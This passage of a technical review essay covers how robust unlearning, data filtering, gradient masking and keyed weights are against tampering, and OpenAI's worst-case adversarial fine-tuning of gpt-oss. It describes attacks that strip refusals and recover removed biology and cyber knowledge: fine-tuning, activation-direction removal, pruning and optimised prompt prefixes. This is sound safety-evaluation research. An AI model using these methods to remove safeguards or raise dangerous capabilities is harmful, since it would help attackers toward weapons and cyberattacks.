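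The first results looked good. Li and colleagues tested an early version, called CUT, which pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice rather than in a random direction. The 7-billion-weight model Zephyr's score on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gets 25%, while its score on the general test MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Probes trained on the activations did little better than guessing. The researchers also ran GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters to make a model comply, on one biology and one cybersecurity question. It broke the refusals of an ordinary 34-billion-weight model within 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. The method also removed too much knowledge, including introductory virology and computer security.

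Li and colleagues were considering closed models, where a developer applies unlearning before offering the model to customers who can only send it prompts. An attacker who has the weights has many more options.

### Bringing the knowledge back

Łucki and colleagues attacked the public RMU version of Zephyr and trained two more versions for comparison. One used NPO, an unlearning method that makes dangerous answers less likely than they were in the original model. The other used ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. They counted whichever of the four answer letters a model gave the highest probability as its answer, so that refusals wouldn't hide knowledge it still had. The original Zephyr scored 64.4% on the biology questions.

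| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing a direction from the activations at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Pruning 0.9–2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

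The ten retain examples covered general biology and excluded the dangerous material, so they can't have taught the model the answers. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely. Removing directions from the activations worked even better on the RMU model. This method doesn't change the weights, so they must already have contained the knowledge the model used to answer.

Every attack in the table extracted more knowledge from the model unlearned with RMU than from a model trained only to refuse. NPO resisted the attacks somewhat better, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by six percentage points before any attack.

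The last row matters for closed models too, since anyone can add a prefix to a prompt. GCG had failed against RMU partly because the random activations disrupted its search. Łucki and colleagues rewrote the attack to find a prefix that stops the model from recognising the subject. With these prefixes, the model chose the right multiple-choice answer much more often, but even the best ones didn't always restore its ability to hold a conversation. A multiple-choice score may therefore overstate what an attacker would get from this attack.

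Deeb and Roger ran their tests mainly on Llama 3's 8-billion-weight model. They retrained it on 628 of the removed facts at a time and tested it on 157 others. They tried three unlearning methods, which were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on forget texts while lowering it on retain texts. None of the three brought the recovery rate below 88%.

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning fails because developers limit its strength to protect the model's other abilities. They increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the material they wanted to keep had fallen to 25%. Even with the model this badly damaged, retraining recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge.

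They also tried their test on a harder case. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of the birthdays. The hidden birthdays were therefore certain to remain in the first half. Accuracy on them fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. But if a method hid each fact in a separate place, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest, so a low score on this test would not prove that the knowledge was gone.

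Unlearning is harder to reverse when the model has only just learned the facts. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birthdays in the normal way and then applied unlearning. After gradient difference and wrong-answer training, less than 35% was recoverable, not far above chance. Many studies teach a model fictional facts in order to remove them again, so they probably make unlearning look more durable than it is. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) uses a benchmark of this kind, and even there attacks that retrain the model did much more damage than attacks through prompts.

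### Eight methods, eleven attacks

Che and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added a public TAR model, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each model in eleven ways. Five attacks used prompts, and six tampered with the model itself. Of those six, two altered activations, one pruned weights, and three fine-tuned the model, one of them on harmless text.

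Each method's score is the drop in accuracy on weapons-related biology questions minus the drop in general ability, divided by the largest possible drop in biology accuracy. For RMU, biology accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.26. General ability, a weighted average of three tests in which conversation counts for half, fell from about 0.65 to 0.59. Guessing would give a biology accuracy of 0.25, so RMU's score is (0.44 − 0.06) / (0.70 − 0.25), or 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

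| Method | Score | Biology accuracy | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breaking | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM (erasure of language memory) | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. TAR resisted eight of nine fine-tuning attacks, but the resulting model could barely hold a conversation, scoring 0.12 compared with 0.78 for the original model. Every method that kept the model useful lost more than 30 points of its apparent unlearning.

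Testing with prompts alone would have ranked these methods quite differently. Circuit Breaking looks almost unbreakable in the fourth column, but nearly all of the knowledge it targeted was still in the model. Che and colleagues argue that tampering can therefore warn of successful prompts that nobody has found yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. The result held for 60 of the 65 when they repeated the comparison with a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team couldn't see.

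This makes sense, since a prompt that doesn't contain the answer can only draw out knowledge that is in the weights, and fine-tuning reaches that knowledge more directly. Against RMU, for example, the best prompt attack here got 34%, but the prefix that Łucki and colleagues designed specifically for RMU got 54% on another model, close to what tampering achieves. So a developer that never intends to release its weights still has a reason to run tampering tests.

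The warning can also be a false alarm, because a high score after fine-tuning doesn't show that any prompt could do the same. Fine-tuning also broke nearly every model, so its results are little help in judging which is safest against prompts. The gentler attacks were more useful for this, since success rates for pruning, altered activations and harmless fine-tuning rose and fell with those of the prompt attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical prediction of how well the worst prompt attack would do raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. However, all 65 models came from the same original, and many were successive checkpoints of one training run, so they are far from 65 independent cases.

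Later work has tried to make unlearning last. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, attributes part of NPO's weakness to the shape of the loss. NPO leaves the weights in a narrow dip, where a small change is enough to undo the unlearning. One variant searches at each step for the most damaging small change to the weights and trains the model to withstand it. The survey reports that this variant matches TAR's robustness, a modest standard given TAR's record, without TAR's compute-heavy simulated attacks.

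*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes another defence, but says researchers still poorly understand why unlearned models relearn so fast. Many papers still judge success by scores measured before an attack. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) presents a method that gets lower WMDP scores than RMU while keeping slightly more general knowledge. But RMU's scores were already close to random guessing in 2024, and they didn't measure how much hazardous knowledge remained in the model.

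### Overwriting a fact

Model editing aims to replace a fact. In the best-known approach, which includes ROME (rank-one model editing), researchers first look for where the model retrieves the fact. They give the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", scramble the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer answers "Paris", and then restore the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer's activations brings "Paris" back, that layer is a candidate for the edit.

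The edit treats a weight matrix *W* in one of these layers as a lookup table. The name of the tower produces a list of activations *k*, the key, and the matrix turns it into *Wk*, from which later layers read off the city. Suppose the editor has found another output, *v*, that makes the model say "Rome". The smallest change to the matrix that produces it is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

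For example, let the rows of *W* be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that it leaves every input unchanged. Let *k* be (3, 4) and *v* be (8, 4). Then *v* − *Wk* is (5, 0), and *k*ᵀ*k* is 25. The edit adds (0.6, 0.8) to the first row and nothing to the second, so the new rows are (1.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The key (3, 4) now gives (8, 4), as intended. The change has rank one, like the removal of a refusal direction, so the smallest adapter can represent it.

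The same formula determines how much the edit changes the outputs for other inputs. An input at right angles to the key, such as (4, −3), gives the same output as before. The input (5, 0) overlaps with the key, so its output changes from (5, 0) to (8, 0). This change is useful if the input came from a reworded question about the tower, but it damages an unrelated fact if the input came from a question about another landmark. Practical methods adjust the formula so that outputs for common inputs change as little as possible, but they can't avoid this trade-off, which gets harder with every additional fact. The edit may also fail on questions that don't start from the tower's name. For example, "Which famous tower is in Paris?" may produce a very different key and still get the old answer.

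Model editing looks fragile as a defence against somebody with the weights. The edit changes one route to the fact and may leave others intact, and an attacker who has the original model can subtract one matrix from the other. Łucki and colleagues cite earlier work by Patil, Hase and Bansal that recovered supposedly deleted information from models. But we can learn little about editing from the main tampering experiments, because none of Che and colleagues' eight methods, or of the methods that Łucki and colleagues and Deeb and Roger attacked, locates a fact and overwrites it. There is no good estimate of how many steps of fine-tuning an edited fact would survive. Running Deeb and Roger's test on several hundred edited facts could provide one.

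A developer can also train a model to believe something false. Another model writes many documents that take the falsehood for granted, and the developer trains the first model on them, hoping it will learn the claim as it would a real fact. A model that confidently believes something false about a weapon might be safer than one with a gap in its knowledge, because an attacker could fill the gap.

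O'Brien and colleagues tried training models on false documents after Anthropic's alignment team reported a successful demonstration of the approach in 2025. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of WMDP's papers on dangerous biology, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one that changed the text drastically and repeatedly brought in school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the last phase of training. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the real material in a later attack, but the method wasn't convincingly better than leaving the dangerous text out. The false documents often raised scores on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that any text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the tests, and that documents rewritten one by one didn't give the models a coherent false belief.

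Deeb and Roger tested a simpler version of the same idea by training on wrong answers. This lowered accuracy less than the other methods did, and the true answers came back after retraining on other facts. Neither experiment used a consistent set of documents built around one falsehood, so neither settles whether a well-planted belief would withstand adversarial fine-tuning.

### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

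If knowledge is so hard to remove from a model, it may be better to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biological threats, training each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter works in two stages, because running a language model over hundreds of millions of documents would take too much computing. They first had a large model extract key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. A simple program then searches every training document for these terms, and about 92% of documents contain too few to need further checking. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, determines which of the rest to drop. The whole procedure took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. They also tried a stricter version that skips the classifier and drops every document flagged by the term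 search, about 8–9% of the data.

Filtering didn't measurably reduce the models' unrelated abilities. The filtered models substantially resisted the full attack of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, both with adapters and with full fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what earlier post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking on a model trained on unfiltered data. This is what one would expect if the filtered models lacked the knowledge, since harmless text can only uncover knowledge a model already has.

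An attack of this length is still cheap, so O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the difficulty of finding good data. They estimate that a useful dataset could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time to put together. That may be true of really dangerous information, but filtering removes documents that the developer was able to collect, so an attacker can often look for them where the developer found them.

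The protection also disappears when the attacker puts the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit Breaking prevented this unless the attacker also fine-tuned the model. How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. An attacker who already has the right paper gains less from a model that can use it in the prompt than from one trained on its contents, though a capable model could still explain the paper or help carry out what it describes.

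Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaving. A model can be rude or comply with a request without knowing any rare facts, whereas the details of a virology method appear in only a few documents. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has failed for some narrow scientific topics and made little difference in gpt-oss. They also say nobody knows how well it can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, where both rely on much the same knowledge. The models in O'Brien and colleagues' main experiment were also small and had no chat training, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

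Document filtering also discards harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, give the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' classifier as 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) discards less by removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of the document. It reports that this gives a better balance between what the model loses and what it keeps than document filtering does, is robust to adversarial fine-tuning, and has a larger effect on larger models. Its classifier still looks for words related to a subject, which are not quite the same as the words that teach a dangerous skill.

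### Knowledge confined to removable weights

Shilov and colleagues try to make mistakes in labelling matter less. Their method, selective gradient masking, lets the model see dangerous text but controls which weights learn from it. The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024). Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the dangerous subject, and the training program then treats each text according to its label:

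- On dangerous text, it calculates all the gradients but sets those of the ordinary weights to zero. If an ordinary weight and a reserved weight have gradients of 0.3 and −0.5, only the second changes.
- On text that is clearly harmless, it switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- On text it can't classify with confidence, it trains all the weights as usual.

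After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The third rule makes the method tolerant of labelling errors. When a dangerous text slips through without a label, it mostly changes the reserved weights, because these already handle the subject. If a data filter missed the same text, the whole model would learn from it. In experiments on models with 8 to 64 million weights, less knowledge from unlabelled dangerous texts leaked into the ordinary weights as the models got larger.

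Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and removed biology. They measured how much biology text an attacker would need to bring the model back to the level of one trained on the full Wikipedia.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filter that drops biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filter that also drops medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million tokens |
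| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Masking was seven times as durable as RMU but no more durable than the strict filter. With masking, the model retains more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than with the filter, but it needs about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. The models tested were very small, and Wikipedia's biology is a broad subject that a real developer would not want to remove.

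A developer could keep the complete model for approved researchers and offer everyone else a version without the reserved weights. The protection would then fail if someone stole the complete model.

### Abilities that need a key

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) go further and publish the restricted ability inside the open model. The model behaves like an ordinary one unless someone uses a secret key to rearrange about 5% of its weights. The rearranged model has abilities that the public one lacks.

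Rearranging the numbers in a function can change its output. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 2, the program adds 1, and the next layer multiplies by 5. An input of 1 gives (1 × 2 + 1) × 5, or 15. If the key swaps the 2 and the 5, the same input gives (1 × 5 + 1) × 2, or 12. In the real models, the key swaps between layers whole neurons and whole attention heads, which are the parts that carry information between tokens.

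Rearranging the weights of a finished model would ruin it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start. During the first stage, the movable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, which forces the public model to rely on the other 95% of the weights. The developer then freezes that 95% and trains the movable weights on the private data, penalizing any change in the public model's predictions. The first stage can take as little as about 5% extra compute.

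El Feghali and colleagues built models with 180 million and 650 million weights. The larger one learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement, while its public arrangement didn't improve. In a separate experiment, the keyed arrangement also learned to follow instructions, winning more than 85% of comparisons on a standard test, against about 15% for the public one. The smaller model memorised 400 invented facts and recalled all of them with the key, but none without it.

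A little fine-tuning often bypassed the passwords in earlier password-locked models. El Feghali and colleagues report that their models resist extraction by fine-tuning and remain protected even if part of the key leaks. The fairest test of that claim is to compare their models with a control model that never saw the private data.

By Deeb and Roger's definition, though, the published weights still contain the restricted knowledge, and only the need for a key keeps people from using it. If an approved user leaks the key, the developer can't issue a new one for copies already downloaded.

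## OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss before its release

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models, along with a paper in which Wallace and colleagues reported how dangerous they had managed to make the larger one. They removed the model's refusals, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests.

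The results informed a formal decision under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to High, and whether the release would add much to what other open models already offered. Wallace and colleagues left self-improvement out of the adversarial fine-tuning because the model was far from High in that category and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

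### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, because anyone who could would have little use for OpenAI's weights.

Money alone doesn't separate those two kinds of attacker. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At $3 an hour, that is about $6.3 million, also a seven-figure sum. This excludes failed experiments, data and salaries, so the assumption is reasonable, but it depends more on expertise than on budget. Even $1 million would buy about 330,000 processor-hours, roughly 10,000 times what O'Brien and colleagues used in their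 long attack on filtered models.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should state such assumptions before testing, and proposes six attributes to specify: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. OpenAI's description covers skill, infrastructure and money fairly well but sets no time horizon, which is a real gap because nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

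It also leaves some doubt about who ends up using the altered model. The High level in biology concerns novices, and Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would have. They therefore treat their results as an upper bound on the help a novice could get. But the person who uses a model need not be the one who altered it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A novice who downloads it gets all the capabilities the team added.

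### Training for compliance and for biology

Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals by rewarding compliance. With only mild tuning of the settings, they cut refusal rates to nearly 0% and preserved the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They used the internal system that OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models, so in this respect the simulated attacker was better equipped than most real ones.

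For biology, the researchers gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on specialist data. The model could pause its reasoning to search the web, read the results and continue, and the reinforcement learning covered the whole sequence. The data combined public question sets, in-house sets built partly with outside experts, and material from OpenAI's earlier work on browsing. In early trials, the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

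OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
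| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished protocols from experts' own work | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly better |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the experts. The altered model remained below the experts on the two troubleshooting tests, even after the targeted training. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model didn't help either.

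The one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge is weak evidence of a real advantage. In the model card, OpenAI ranks o3 first on the same test, and Zhang puts o3's lead at 1.2 points. The results may differ because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint, while the model card covers the release version. Some of the tests also have margins of error several points wide.

The overall "below o3" result also comes from OpenAI's own tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, and on average the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. After a wider assessment that included manual probing, SecureBio still rated gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth.

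### Half the biology data, much the same ability

Before the worst-case training, OpenAI had tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of biology by filtering hazardous material out of the original training text and cutting several biology-related datasets to about half their size. To check whether the halving had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not gone through the same cut. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing, using the same data as for gpt-oss, and the two models performed about equally well on the biology tests.

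This is weaker evidence against data filtering than it may look. If a developer drops half the documents in a dataset at random, a fact that appears in 20 documents has only about a one-in-a-million chance of disappearing completely, because all 20 would have to be dropped. A fact that appears in a single document has an even chance. Halving therefore leaves most widely repeated facts in the data, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on their subject. Comparing o4-mini with gpt-oss is also a poor controlled experiment, since the models differ in more than their biology text.

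Wallace and colleagues also suggest, more reassuringly, that if halving the text weakened the model so little, an attacker might gain little by training it on more biology text. They did not test this, and they acknowledge as a limitation that restoring the filtered documents could produce further gains, because many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

### Training for cybersecurity

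The cyber training used capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of characters. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 high-school, college and uncategorised challenges, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools. It could also browse the web, but the researchers blocked every site they could find that contained solutions.

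The training achieved little. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that the altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3. A harder test required the model to carry out an attack from beginning to end in each of five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. No model completed any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues imply that hints made some difference, but according to the model card, no model succeeded even with hints.

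The cyber training helped much less than the biology training, partly because the original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser was also nearly useless. The trained model didn't try it on 74% of occasions and found something helpful on only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in working through long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or dropping a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on such work, and training on a few hundred contest problems added little.

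The researchers also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and had it propose several next steps and pick the best. Neither method added more than four points.

An attacker can also make repeated attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Real attempts are correlated, because a model that misreads a problem once will probably misread it again. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this by replacing *k* with *k*^α and fitting both *p* and α to their results. If *p* is 5%, an attacker needs 28 independent attempts for a 75% chance of success, but about 730 attempts if α is 0.5.

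For the professional challenges, OpenAI's researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. They consider this practical for someone searching public source code for flaws on a private machine, but it would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed all the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The company released gpt-oss but not the altered versions.

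### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR read an early draft with preliminary results from o4-mini, a description of the training data and transcripts of the tests, then questioned the researchers. It did not test gpt-oss itself.

METR could recommend only changes that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the training or the tests, and would take no more than 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the model. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this didn't alter its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

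METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table shows eight. METR considers five of the six urgent ones implemented and the last partly addressed. Some of the recommendations considerably improved the test. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance, reran every model on it, and added the protocols with planted errors to the training data.

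OpenAI received 22 recommendations from the reviewers and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled urgent. It explained why it rejected the other three urgent ones. For example, a reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, replying that the test gave a signal nothing else did.

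METR had also focused on ProtocolQA. It said o3 was close to the High threshold and had already passed the expert baseline on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA. Much therefore seemed to depend on that one test, and METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High and justify them. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, considering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, its reasoning for them or how it had registered them.

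OpenAI has a reason to rely on judgement rather than fixed scores, since a model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. But its own figures show why METR pressed the issue. OpenAI gives two expert baselines for Tacit Knowledge, 80% for the experts' most common answers and 63% for the 80th percentile of individual experts. Every model in the comparison beats the lower baseline, but none beats the higher one. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI describes 54% as the 80th percentile in the paper but as the consensus baseline in the model card. An outsider can't tell which score a model would have to exceed, or whether OpenAI would have set the same threshold if gpt-oss had scored a few points higher.

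As a compromise, METR suggests that companies that need to revise their thresholds as new tests appear could show each new version to the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses it.

### Does "below o3" mean "safe to release"?

If o3 was close to High in biology, so was the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which trailed it by a few points on some tests and matched it on others. That leaves little margin for error in the estimate of its abilities. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released a month earlier, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have fallen short of the worst case. Their datasets were fairly small and included no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software, and their tools were simple compared with systems that divide a task among several agents.

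OpenAI also keeps control of o3 after release, which it can't do with gpt-oss. For this reason, Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a risk threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Part of their argument doesn't apply here, because it concerns the ability of the model as released, and OpenAI measured ability after adversarial fine-tuning. The rest does apply, so an open model just below High is less safe than a closed one at the same level.

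OpenAI's case is stronger where it compares gpt-oss with other open models. Wallace and colleagues did not have the capacity to fine-tune DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 in the same way, so they compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with models that were mostly in their released form. This underestimates what an attacker could do with the other models, and therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. The conclusion that it added little still holds, at least for tests where another model came close in its released form. The exception is TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss clearly beat the others even before the adversarial fine-tuning.

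Because these experiments are missing, the comparison doesn't rule out that the same training would have taken Kimi K2 past the High threshold. If it would have, an attacker could already have built a dangerous model, and the finding that gpt-oss is no worse than Kimi K2 would be poor reassurance.

Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that comparing each release only with its predecessors can let risk build up through small increases. If every new open model scored two points above the best existing one, each developer could truthfully say that its release made little difference, but the best score would rise by 20 points after ten releases. Wallace and colleagues therefore say that developers should consider absolute risk too, and Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

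The test's results will also become less reliable over time, because OpenAI measured what a strong team could do with the methods of mid-2025, and the weights will still be available to people with later methods. The cyber results seem especially likely to become outdated. The model mostly failed at managing time and using tools, and better software around a model can partly make up for that without any change to the weights. An attacker can also train gpt-oss on the output of newer and more capable models. OpenAI tried a similar approach in 2025 with solutions from a precursor of o3, without success, but a more capable teacher model might produce a different result.

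So far, newer open models have overtaken gpt-oss before anyone had much reason to improve it. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can build working cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but they note that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Hackers now have little reason to start from gpt-oss. This makes OpenAI's release look less consequential in hindsight and shows how quickly conclusions about "existing open models" go out of date.

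### Whether other developers have published such tests

Apart from gpt-oss, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They add that most technical reports for such models contain no tampering tests of any kind. They warn that without shared tests, evaluators may miss harmful abilities, and developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in ordinary evaluations.

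The omission isn't due to confidence in the safeguards. A table that the Future of Life Institute compiled in late 2025 lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for open weights from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. OpenAI writes in the model card that anyone assessing an open release should test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, "including by fine-tuning".

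*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the clearest example of a related test from that year. The Swiss team tested every release candidate of its open model, which reads images as well as text, by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. For scenarios with malicious users, such as weapons, disinformation and child sexual abuse, the team also tested abliterated versions, from which it had removed the refusals. It wanted to confirm that the model lacked the dangerous abilities and wasn't just refusing to use them. The results went into a report that informed the release decision. Outside evaluators, including the Swiss government's laboratory for nuclear, biological and chemical protection, had early access to the candidates.

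This published tampering test was run before a release and cost far less than OpenAI's, but it covers only the first of OpenAI's two aims. Abliteration exposes abilities the model already has, while an attacker with data and a budget can add to them. In biology, a large part of OpenAI's gains came from removing refusals, so this test may detect much of the danger there. It would miss whatever a browser and specialist training add.

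Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights until 28 August, because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws and Z.ai wanted to harden it first. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, write that vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before wider access began. They mention safety evaluations in their account of the release but not adversarial fine-tuning, although in the same document they call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release".

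Casper and colleagues' observation therefore still appears to hold for adversarial fine-tuning in late 2026, though not for tampering tests in general. One of the year's many model cards could easily contain an exception, and a developer may run such a test without publishing it.

Repeating the first half of OpenAI's experiment on GLM-5.3 would add little, because Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts using simple techniques that didn't change the weights. Repeating the second half would be more informative. Z.ai reports that the released model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for its predecessor. Extra cyber training barely improved gpt-oss, but gpt-oss was a weaker model with different faults, so its result is a poor guide to how far a well-funded attacker could raise GLM-5.3's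 score.

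## Testing through a training service that keeps the weights

OpenAI's researchers could train gpt-oss however they liked because the company was about to publish the weights. A team testing a closed model under SL3 can't work this way, since nobody may read the weights directly. RAND's first suggestion is to keep the weights on a server and let researchers use them only through functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse.

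### RAND's forward and backward calls

To support fine-tuning, RAND proposes two such functions, open only to trusted researchers. The first takes the embeddings of a prompt's tokens, runs the model forward and returns the final layer's outputs. The researcher then calculates the gradients, which measure how the loss would change with each output. The second function takes these gradients, works backwards through the model and returns the gradients at the input.

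If a model only multiplies its input by a weight of 3, the forward call returns 6 for an input of 2. If the researcher wanted 4 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient at the output is 6 − 4, or 2. The backward call multiplies this gradient by the weight and returns 6, the rate at which the loss would rise if the input increased.

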